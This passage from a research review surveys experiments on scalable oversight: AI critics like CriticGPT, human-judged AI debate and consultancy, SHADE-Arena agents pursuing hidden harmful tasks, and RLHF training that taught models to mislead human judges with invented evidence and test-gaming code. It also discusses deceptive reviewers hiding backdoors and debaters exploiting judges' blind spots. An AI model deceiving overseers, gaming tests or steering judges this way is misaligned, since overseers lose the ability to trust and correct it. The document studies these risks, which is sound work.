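On the three deception tasks, the AI's confidence scores were no guide to whether its answers were right. A useful score is usually higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, but here it was higher only about half the time. In SHADE-Arena, a set of records in which AI agents sometimes carry out a hidden harmful task, the AI judged about 40% of the cases wrongly while remaining confident. Adjusting the scores can't solve this, because there is no difference between the scores for right and wrong answers to build on. For oversight, the lack of useful confidence scores on these tasks is the most worrying result in the study, since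 deceptive behaviour is one of the main things human overseers would need to catch.

People and AI made different mistakes on some of these tasks. In SHADE-Arena, people noticed behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI caught wrong amounts in routine transactions. In another set, people noticed when an assistant steered a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, and the AI noticed suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest using the type of threat, instead of confidence, to decide whether a case goes to a person or the AI. They found these patterns by reading the disagreements afterwards, sometimes only a few of them, and have not tested the idea on new cases.

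#### Suggested answers

Xu's team also tried two kinds of help on the least confident questions. In the first, 46 people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. About two-thirds of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, although these made up fewer than four in ten:

| | No help | With two suggested answers |
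|---|---|---|
| AI's main answer was right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI's main answer was wrong | 19.3% | 24.6%, not a significant change |

When the AI was wrong, people adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but it does not meet the stricter definition, because people with AI help did no worse on these questions, on average, than people without it. Those with help would mostly have been wrong without it. The suggestions gave them little information they could use to spot the AI's mistakes. Sometimes the second suggestion was correct, but people tended to settle on the first.

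The instructions allowed people in the "no help" group to use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so the experiment may understate how much the suggestions added.

#### Breaking a question into parts

In the second kind of help, GPT-5 mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those for which its confidence was high, passed the rest to a person, and then combined the answers. This raised accuracy on the factual search questions from 45% to 55%, a difference of only two questions out of 20. Results also improved on long stories, but there the AI passed almost nothing to people, so they contributed little to the gain.

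On the deception tasks, the method got all 17 questions wrong. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a student to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5 mini turned this into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the people helping could not judge that.

A better prompt could probably prevent that particular failure. But any system that divides up a task also determines what its human overseers look at, and if it omits the important question, accurate answers to the smaller ones won't prevent a mistake.

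### Critics

A critic also directs people's attention, but to possible flaws in an answer. The hope is that checking a specific criticism is easier than finding a flaw unaided, just as an error in a sum is easier to confirm once someone has pointed to the wrong digit.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, reports the early experiment whose design later studies followed. Paid raters looked for flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Half of them also saw eight critiques written by a language model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Some summaries contained a flaw that their writers had deliberately hidden, so the researchers could check whether raters found a known error.

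| Summaries with a hidden flaw | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The people who wrote the summaries judged whether each criticism was valid. AI assistance hardly changed the share of valid criticisms, but raters made more criticisms in total, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. Raters edited only 15% of the AI critiques they adopted.

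Raters who had the critic found fault with 78% of the model's ordinary summaries, compared with 54% for raters without it, and gave lower scores. The experiment can't show whether they were more accurate or just more suspicious, because no one had established which of those summaries were sound. It also didn't score the critic alone on the same task, so it shows that people judged better with the critic's help, but not whether they did better than the critic would have alone.

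Saunders and colleagues found that their models could often classify an answer as flawed without producing a critique that pointed out the flaw. They found no clear sign that this gap closed as models grew. A judge who depends on written critiques would miss such flaws.

#### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, made the comparison that the earlier study lacked. They trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to find mistakes in computer code written by ChatGPT. For many of the tests, contractors planted subtle bugs in working answers. The contractors had access to an AI critic as they worked and were supposed to choose bugs that it missed at least once in three tries.

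The human reviewers came from the same pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' Python programming experience, spent about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs than they did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. Other contractors, who did not know who had written each review, preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for naturally occurring bugs.

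The critic described nonexistent bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. Critiques with more complaints included more real bugs but also more invented ones.

In a third condition, reviewers started from CriticGPT's draft and could delete, edit or add comments:

| | Real problems covered | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | fewest | fewest |
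| CriticGPT alone | many more | most |
| Reviewer with CriticGPT | about as many as CriticGPT alone | in between |

Reviewers working with CriticGPT often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they mainly helped by filtering out false alarms. Together they did not find noticeably more bugs than CriticGPT alone. But for a given number of false alarms, the team caught more real problems than CriticGPT did at any of its settings. This is a form of complementarity, although it would not show up in a test that counted only the bugs found. OpenAI reports that other contractors preferred the team's reviews to those of an unaided person more than 60% of the time.

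Whether the extra false alarms are worth accepting depends on how the reviews are used. If a false complaint only wastes a minute of a programmer's time, they probably are. But if developers use the reviews to train a model, consistent false complaints could teach it to avoid good code. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know the right balance for training, and they did not test whether training a model on the assisted reviews improves it.

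#### Answers that a first rater had called flawless

The same team also ran its critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had marked as flawless, most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Reviewers who saw no critique gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers marked as flawless.

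The fourfold difference overstates how many more errors people find with a critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% covers flawless answers in general. If the critic had objected to half of the answers, the 24% would amount to 12% of all answers. Some reviewers may also have accepted a complaint because it sounded convincing, as people in other experiments accepted wrong explanations. These answers had no planted flaws against which to check the complaints. The result is still good evidence that a critic can direct reviewers to answers worth a second look, which is useful when there are too many to check twice.

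#### Since CriticGPT

Some products now include critics. Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025), in *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally*, describe one that Google built into Jules, its coding agent. The critic reviews each proposed change before the user sees it, which may produce better code, but no human judges the code at that step. The announcement does not report whether users judge the finished code more accurately.

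There have been few new trials with human judges. The warden that Wachowiak and colleagues tested was a kind of critic. It protected people from manipulation, but it shared CriticGPT's main weakness of raising false alarms, in this case about honest advisers. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a much smaller trial, in which four reviewers scored a conference submission based on a single AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

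With only four people, the closer agreement could be due to chance, and without a correct score, it can't show whether accuracy improved. But it is consistent with people beginning to think alike after reading the same critique, which would matter for majority votes. In Jain's experiments, combining several raters improved accuracy because they made different mistakes. If a shared critic leads them all to the same mistake, adding more raters will not correct it.

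## Experiments in which people judge AI debates

When an AI critic comments on an answer, nobody checks the critic, but in a debate two opposing AIs can point out each other's mistakes before the judge decides. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people judging them. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that an AI trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth. The experiments with human judges test the simpler question of whether people judge more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one AI.

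### How a debate and a consultancy run

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used a typical procedure. Their debates about COVID-19 claims ran as follows:

1. The judge read a claim, answered "true" or "false" and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100.
2. One AI argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false.
3. The judge read both arguments and could question either AI.
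4. The AIs replied to the judge and to each other, and the judge responded again, until there had been three rounds.
5. The judge answered again, gave a new confidence rating and explained the decision.

A consultancy had the same steps but only one AI, the consultant, which was equally likely to argue for the right or wrong answer. Its instructions put winning ahead of "absolute honesty". The judge had to work out from its arguments and its replies to questions whether its answer was right. All the AIs ran on GPT-4o and could cite web pages that the researchers had collected, including misinformation that supported the false side. The judges could not consult these sources themselves.

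The consultant is wrong half the time, partly so that the judge starts with no better odds than in a debate, which always has one right side and one wrong side. The set-up is also meant as a worst case. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to represent an AI trained on human ratings that has learned to sound right whether or not it is.

### Early experiments with short stories

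The first experiments used arguments written by people. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers chose between two answers to questions about stories of about 5,000 words. They had 90 seconds per question, too little time to read the story. One condition gave them only the story. A second added short excerpts that writers had picked to support each answer, and a third also added a written argument for each answer. The excerpts made people more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

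That experiment had no rebuttals, so the same team added them in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges got 75% of questions right with the story and the excerpts, and 72% when they also read the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not significant. The opposing fact-checks in Jain's experiment, which amounted to a one-turn debate, did not help raters either.

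In both of Parrish's experiments, judges could look through the story. Michael and colleagues withheld it, so judges knew only what the debaters told them. Debaters could quote short passages, and the software marked genuine quotations so that judges could trust them. The debaters and judges were 19 people at New York University, most of them from its debate team. The researchers also tested GPT-4 as a debater and consultant, with human judges.

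In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with GPT-4 Turbo. Each turn, the AI wrote 16 drafts and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive one. The judges were 21 people whom the researchers had trained and selected from a group of 30.

| Experiment | Who argued | Judges' accuracy after debate | After consultancy |
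|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |

Judges who saw no arguments were right 60% of the time in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, nearly all judges started out close to 50% confident in each answer.

GPT-4 did no better in debates than in consultancies, partly because it was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of sessions, often by leaving things out. In 52% of the mistaken judgments after human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the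 opponent can quote that evidence, but in 46% of the mistaken judgments after human debates, the honest debater had missed evidence that would have helped.

Michael's judges also gave a probability for each answer, and the researchers scored them with this formula:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds requested)

A judge who put 90% on the right answer lost about 0.15 points, while one who put 90% on the wrong answer lost 3.3. Judges averaged −0.89 after human debates and −1.24 after human consultancies, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by saying 50% at once. Most of that shortfall came from the penalty for extra rounds, since human consultancies averaged four rounds, compared with 2.7 for human debates. Judges also tended to be overconfident in human consultancies.

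Khan's judges were more accurate when they were confident. Among the judgments they made after only reading a debate, those with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate. Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read a finished transcript.

These experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the AIs answering each other and how much from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) offers a clue, using trained debaters and an AI judge. It compared debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads two separate cases, one for each answer, that do not respond to each other:

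| | One consultant | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder questions | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage over a single consultant on the easier questions, and about 60% of it on the harder ones. Human judges might respond differently.

The marked quotations probably matter a great deal. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who had not read the story could not tell. Few disputes outside the laboratory have an agreed text that settles them.

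### Claims people already have opinions about

The judges in the story experiments had no opinions about the stories. To test people who did have opinions, Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The 121 claims were harder than those beliefs alone could settle. One was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies:

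| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Before and after consultancy | Gap between final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points, not significant |

Rahman and colleagues highlight the 15.2-point advantage for judges with mainstream beliefs, which is the difference between those judges' final accuracy after the two procedures. Debate itself improved their accuracy by 6.9 points, almost the same as the sceptics' gain of 7.0.

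The gap was larger for mainstream judges because a single wrong adviser misled them more often. The published counts give the final accuracy after each kind of consultancy:

| Judges | Consultant was right | Consultant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86.1% | 28.6% |
| Sceptical | 81.8% | 46.8% |
| All | 83.9% | 37.4% |

People who doubt official advice on vaccines may also be slower to accept an AI's word, but the researchers did not test why the groups differed. In their statistical model, the groups did not differ significantly in how much debate helped compared with consultancy (p = 0.13).

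A bigger problem is that the consultancies came first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were more practised and more carefully selected. They started with about the same accuracy as before, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments, which would inflate the 10-point gap. The gain of 6.9 points within the debates is more reliable evidence, though no group reconsidered its answers without AI for comparison.

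Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancies. As in Michael's experiment, people who heard from a consultant ended up overconfident.

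### Claims about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used topics on which most people have only a vague opinion, such as supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and mirror molecules. People chose between a true statement and a false one, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them and then lost interest. The researchers wrote the statements, and no subject experts checked them.

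The debaters and the consultant ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The debaters wrote up to 100 words per turn for three rounds, without seeing the other's argument for that round. Each participant judged only one session, so nobody carried over practice or suspicion from an earlier one.

| What people did | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
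| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

(The paper gives a total of 507 human decisions, but the groups add up to 493.)

Only the 16.3-point gain in the second row was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running several tests. It probably overstates the usual effect, because that group happened to start well below 50%. The two groups in the bottom rows read the same kind of debate and answered again before any discussion. The 324 people in these three groups improved from 48.5% to 58.6%, or about 10 points. That estimate is based on more people and is less affected by one group's low starting score.

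However, the low starting accuracy does not fully explain the result. In the group of 92, 19 of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer (35%) switched to the right one, while only four of the 38 who began with the right answer (11%) abandoned it. With a consultant, people changed their minds about equally often whether they had started out wrong (41%) or right (44%), yet their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

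People could question the consultant but could only read the debates. This probably did not favour debate, since questioning the debaters made no difference in Khan's experiment.

#### Starting beliefs

Before the session, Carro and colleagues asked each person about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. Those with the wrong general belief were right about the specific claim 20.0% of the time before the debate and 44.4% after it. Those with the right general belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. With fewer than 50 people in each group, neither gain was statistically significant after correction. Debate seems to have corrected many people's mistaken views, but most of those who started with the wrong general belief still gave the wrong answer afterward.

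#### Related claims

To see whether people had learned something more general, the researchers gave 89 judges a debate on one claim and then asked them about a different claim on the same topic. For example, someone persuaded that supersonic airliners had existed might also work out that a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight rather than a test. The judges were right 58.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%), not significantly better than guessing.

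Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over, because this score was close to the 57.6% achieved by people who judged the claim they had seen debated. But with so few people, the true difference between the groups could be as large as 15 points, so the comparison doesn't show whether anything carries over. Even a clear success would have shown only that people could apply what they had just read. A test of unaided accuracy would need claims on other topics and a delay after the debate.

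#### Votes and discussion

Majority votes improved accuracy in Jain's experiments, and Carro and colleagues used existing data to test them on debates. They sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read and judged the same debate, and counted their votes. The majority was right in 62.5% of groups after the debate, up from 43.1% before. When they weighted each vote in proportion to the person's confidence, 65.3% of groups were right after the debate, up from 45.8% before.

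The gain from voting is about what we would expect if people made independent mistakes. Three such people, each right 58.6% of the time, would have a correct majority 62.8% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to 65.3%, a difference of two groups out of 72. Weighting still makes sense, because confident judges were more often right. Among people who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% had chosen the right answer.

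Talking did not improve accuracy in the same way. In one condition, two to four people discussed the claim in an online chat for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person talked with two AIs that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could be due to chance. A developer who wants reliable ratings may do better to collect separate votes than to have raters reach a view together.

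### When AIs are the judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker AI systems to judge debates between stronger ones. Results are less consistent with AI judges than with human ones. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% with neither. Rahman's AI judges also did better with debate than with consultancy. Judges given an age, background and set of COVID-19 beliefs copied from the human participants reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without such a profile and 70.1% for people.

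Carro and colleagues found no such pattern. The table shows judges that had no assigned beliefs:

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0%, not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3%, not significant |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8%, not significant |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9%, not significant |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

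Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Khan's AI judges had not seen the story, so they could learn a lot from the quotations. Carro's judges had probably seen the facts in their training data, so a debate could add little, and a good case for the wrong answer could persuade them to reject what they knew. According to Carro and colleagues, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) likewise found that when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

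Juries of AI judges did not reliably help either. The researchers gave some judges a correct general belief and others a wrong one, then had them vote on the claim or discuss it. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Discussion helped only in a panel of seven that mixed models and personas, raising accuracy from 58% to 64%. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and in panels of copies, judges who were right but in the minority often gave in to the majority.

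Before reading any debate, the five commercial models used as AI judges answered between 85% and 93% of Carro's questions correctly, while people who had read one were right about 59% of the time. Someone who asked GPT-4o for its verdict and copied it would have done far better than someone who judged a debate. The AI also did better in the story experiment by Khan and colleagues, but the gap was small. People scored 88% after a debate, and an AI that could read the story scored 92.5%. Debate improved people's assisted accuracy in both experiments, but neither is evidence of complementarity.

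### One adviser that is usually right

An adviser that is wrong half the time is an easy opponent for debate. The AI systems people actually use are right more often than that, and nobody would choose to consult one that tossed a coin. Rahman's counts make it possible to estimate how good a single adviser would have to be to match debate. With one adviser that is right a share p of the time,

accuracy = p × 83.9% + (1 − p) × 37.4%

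Debate gave 70.1%, and the two are equal when p is about 0.70:

| How often the adviser is right | Judge's accuracy with the adviser | Judge's accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.7% | 70.1% |
| 60% | 65.3% | 70.1% |
| 70% | 70.0% | 70.1% |
| 80% | 74.6% | 70.1% |
| 90% | 79.3% | 70.1% |

So on claims like these, people would do better with one ordinary adviser than with a debate if the adviser were right more than about 70% of the time. The threshold was about 74% for mainstream judges and 63% for sceptics. It is higher where debate works better. In Michael's experiment with human debaters, it was about 86%, assuming half of the consultants were honest.

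The calculation assumes that people would rely on a better adviser just as they relied on one that was right half the time. They might well trust it more, as participants in Jones's experiments did when they got feedback on their adviser's record. That would hardly change the accuracy needed to match debate, because even a judge who copied every verdict would do so with an adviser that was right 70.1% of the time. A more persuasive adviser would need to be more accurate. If people were right only 20% of the time when the adviser was wrong, and no more often than before when it was right, it would have to be right about 78% of the time.

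Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic adviser in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people difficult two-option questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and told them it was usually, but not always, correct. Everyone could chat with it freely, but half first read its arguments for both answers, much as in double consultancy. Reading the arguments did not make people more accurate overall, although it did on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Si's experiment with explanations for both sides had the same trade-off.

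In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people checked GPT-4's long answers by researching them online, and some also had GPT-4's guidance on what to look up. Both groups became more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot had outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. They concluded that some of the success came from people already knowing answers that the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

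#### The case for the harsher test

People who work on assisted oversight have a good reply to this calculation. An adviser's average accuracy matters if its mistakes are ordinary and somebody can count them, but oversight is for cases where the AI may be wrong on purpose or in ways that nobody can detect. Suppose an AI reviews 1,000 pieces of code and lies only about the one that contains a hidden way in for an attacker. It is right 99.9% of the time, but a judge who trusts it will miss the only serious problem.

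For that case, the useful comparison is between 70.1% accuracy after a debate and 37.4% after hearing from one adviser arguing for the wrong answer. Debate is much better, but judges still get about three in ten answers wrong, so it would be a weak safeguard on its own.

Nobody can look up p for such questions either. An AI's record on questions with known answers is weak evidence of how it will do on questions that people cannot check, particularly if it behaves differently when it expects a check. Training can make this worse. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* warns that training through consultancy with a weak judge could amplify a consultant's wrong behaviour.

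Khan and colleagues found some support for this worry in their tests with AI judges. Judges became less accurate as consultants were made more persuasive, because the extra persuasiveness helped consultants more when they were wrong. In debates, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. If people respond the same way, debate's advantage over a single adviser would grow as AI systems become better at arguing.

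A fairer test would compare debate with an adviser that chooses which answer to defend and has been trained to convince the judge. None of the experiments with human judges described here made this comparison. Recchia and colleagues note that even without such training, an adviser that picks its own side, a setup called "open consultancy", is hard to beat reliably. Khan and colleagues point out that their debaters had been trained in ways that tend to make them honest, so it is unclear whether debate would work with AIs that were trying to deceive.

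## Theory and training experiments on convincing a judge

In most debates that people have judged, researchers told each AI which answer to defend. A developer who used debate for oversight would also train the AI on the judge's decisions, so that whatever persuades the judge becomes more common. That could make the AI more truthful or better at fooling the judge, depending on which is the easier way to win.

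### Training on human approval

Developers already train models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ratings are expensive, so the reward usually comes from a second model that predicts them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this training affects people's ability to catch mistakes.

Researchers trained two small open models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a model that predicted either people's ratings of similar arguments or the preferences of chatbot users. The other wrote Python programs. A pilot study had found that people check code with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded this model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

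People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Judgments that were wrong, before → after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
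|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, chatbot users' preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

Training raised by 6 to 14 percentage points the share of answers that people approved, but hardly improved the answers' accuracy. In the first row, people judged wrongly more than half the time after training, even though they worked at least as long as before.

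Before training, the first model often contradicted itself, for example by defending one answer and then concluding with the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Training on approval had thus removed one of the main clues that people used to catch wrong explanations in the experiment by Si and colleagues. The programs became harder to read and better at passing the kind of tests people write. In one case, a program passed every test its human judge wrote but only 27% of the full set.

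When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause. The models were small, the judges were rushed and two simple tests are a crude reward, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems. A result about detecting deception is harder to dismiss. A method that reads a model's internal activity had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead by themselves. Tests with AIs that researchers have instructed to deceive may overstate how easy deception is to detect.

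### The argument for debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed changing the reward so that AIs earn it only by winning a debate. Two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. They hoped this would train AIs to be truthful, which depends on lies being easier to refute than to defend. The AIs choose their own answers and may both give the same one. After training, users can take the answer without running a debate.

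Suppose Alice, one of the AIs, says there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but doesn't have time to count all the primes.

1. Alice must split the total and gives four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob, the other AI, disputes the second half.
2. Alice gives two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. Bob disputes 9 to 12.
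3. Alice gives one from 9 to 10 and one from 11 to 12. Bob disputes 9 to 10.
4. Alice now has to name the prime and picks 9. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins.

If Alice's total is false, at least one of her halves must also be false, and Bob can dispute it. If she had given the true total and true halves, any half Bob disputed would have proved correct. Each split halves the range, so even with a million numbers, the judge would check only one number after about 20 splits. Irving and colleagues compare this to a game of Go, which an amateur can score without understanding the moves.

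They state the general case in terms of complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Let H(q, x₀, x₁, …) be the judge's decision on question q after statements x₀, x₁ and so on. With best play, Alice wins if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Alice has an opening statement and, whatever Bob replies, a further reply, and so on until the judge accepts. A fast judge who hears one statement can settle problems in NP, those for which someone can supply a short proof to check. With a long enough debate, the same judge can settle all problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, since it assumes debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

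"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) could test debate only on images. The judge was a small neural network that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name its false answer in advance, because it could then change its story as the debate went on.

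### What the judge must be able to do

The argument needs a judge who:

- can settle the final step correctly, even if it contains terms the judge doesn't understand, as a dispute over an advanced proof might;
- gives up a mistaken belief when the argument goes against it;
- decides on the disputed point alone, so that a debater with one moving argument and one refuted argument loses;
- rewards a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if the debater can defend the claim that nobody can settle the question;
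- reaches a stable view, instead of siding with whoever spoke last.

Debate also needs debaters of similar ability and evidence they can't fake. Irving and colleagues accept that people may not be good enough judges and that finding out requires experiments. In their original version, a judge automatically votes against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule in their debates about short stories. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites a later argument that debate helps only judges above some minimum ability.

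It also describes a safeguard called cross-examination. A debater may erase the opponent's memory of the debate so far, ask whether a statement is true, and use the answer in the debate. An opponent who can't tell how the answer will be used should find it harder to keep a false story consistent.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-number dispute, Bob could always tell which half was false, but he can't always locate the error in a false argument. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 1,000 plausible steps. Bob knows that at least one is wrong, but finding it would take more computing than either AI has. If only one is wrong and Bob picks a step at random, the step he picks is correct 999 times in 1,000, and Alice wins. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. OpenAI encountered the problem around 2020, when it ran debates between people about counterintuitive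 physics questions. Obfuscated arguments undermine the judge's basic inference that a claim is probably true if a capable opponent could not refute it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, shift the burden of finding a flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true.
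3. Alice picks one whose probability is wrong, and commits to whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is small enough for the judge to check.

If the flaw is too well hidden for either of them to find, Bob can give low probabilities and Alice can't show that any particular one is unreasonable, so Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice while using about as much computing as Alice.

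But Bob can also defeat some true arguments. An argument might have 1,000 steps that must all hold. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99.9%, Alice can hardly object to any of his estimates, yet with independent errors the chance that every step holds is only 37%. An honest Alice is sure to win only with an argument that is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts barely affect the conclusion. For a computer program, that might mean having enough overlapping tests that no single one is decisive. The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety.

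The first version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. The theorem describes the best strategies in the game but doesn't show whether training would find them.

### Mistakes that judges share

These proofs assume the judge answers the small questions correctly. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes random mistakes from systematic ones. Asking a question more times will reveal the right answer if the mistakes are random, but not if people reliably get it wrong.

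Debate could make a judge's systematic errors more harmful, because the debaters influence which question the judge ends up deciding. Even if a judge is right on 95% of small questions, a dishonest debater trained on many of that judge's decisions could learn which questions the judge gets wrong and steer each debate towards them. Carro and colleagues found that most people who began with a false belief about a topic still gave the wrong answer after a debate, even though nobody had trained the debaters to exploit that belief.

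Irving, Christiano and Amodei had suggested a majority vote among several judges as one remedy. The arithmetic shows where it works:

| Share of people who get the question right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 15 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 95% |
| 40% | 35% | 21% |

A jury corrects individual members' mistakes but makes a common misconception more likely to win. To correct the misconception, the jury would need members who don't share it, or a way to give those members more weight.

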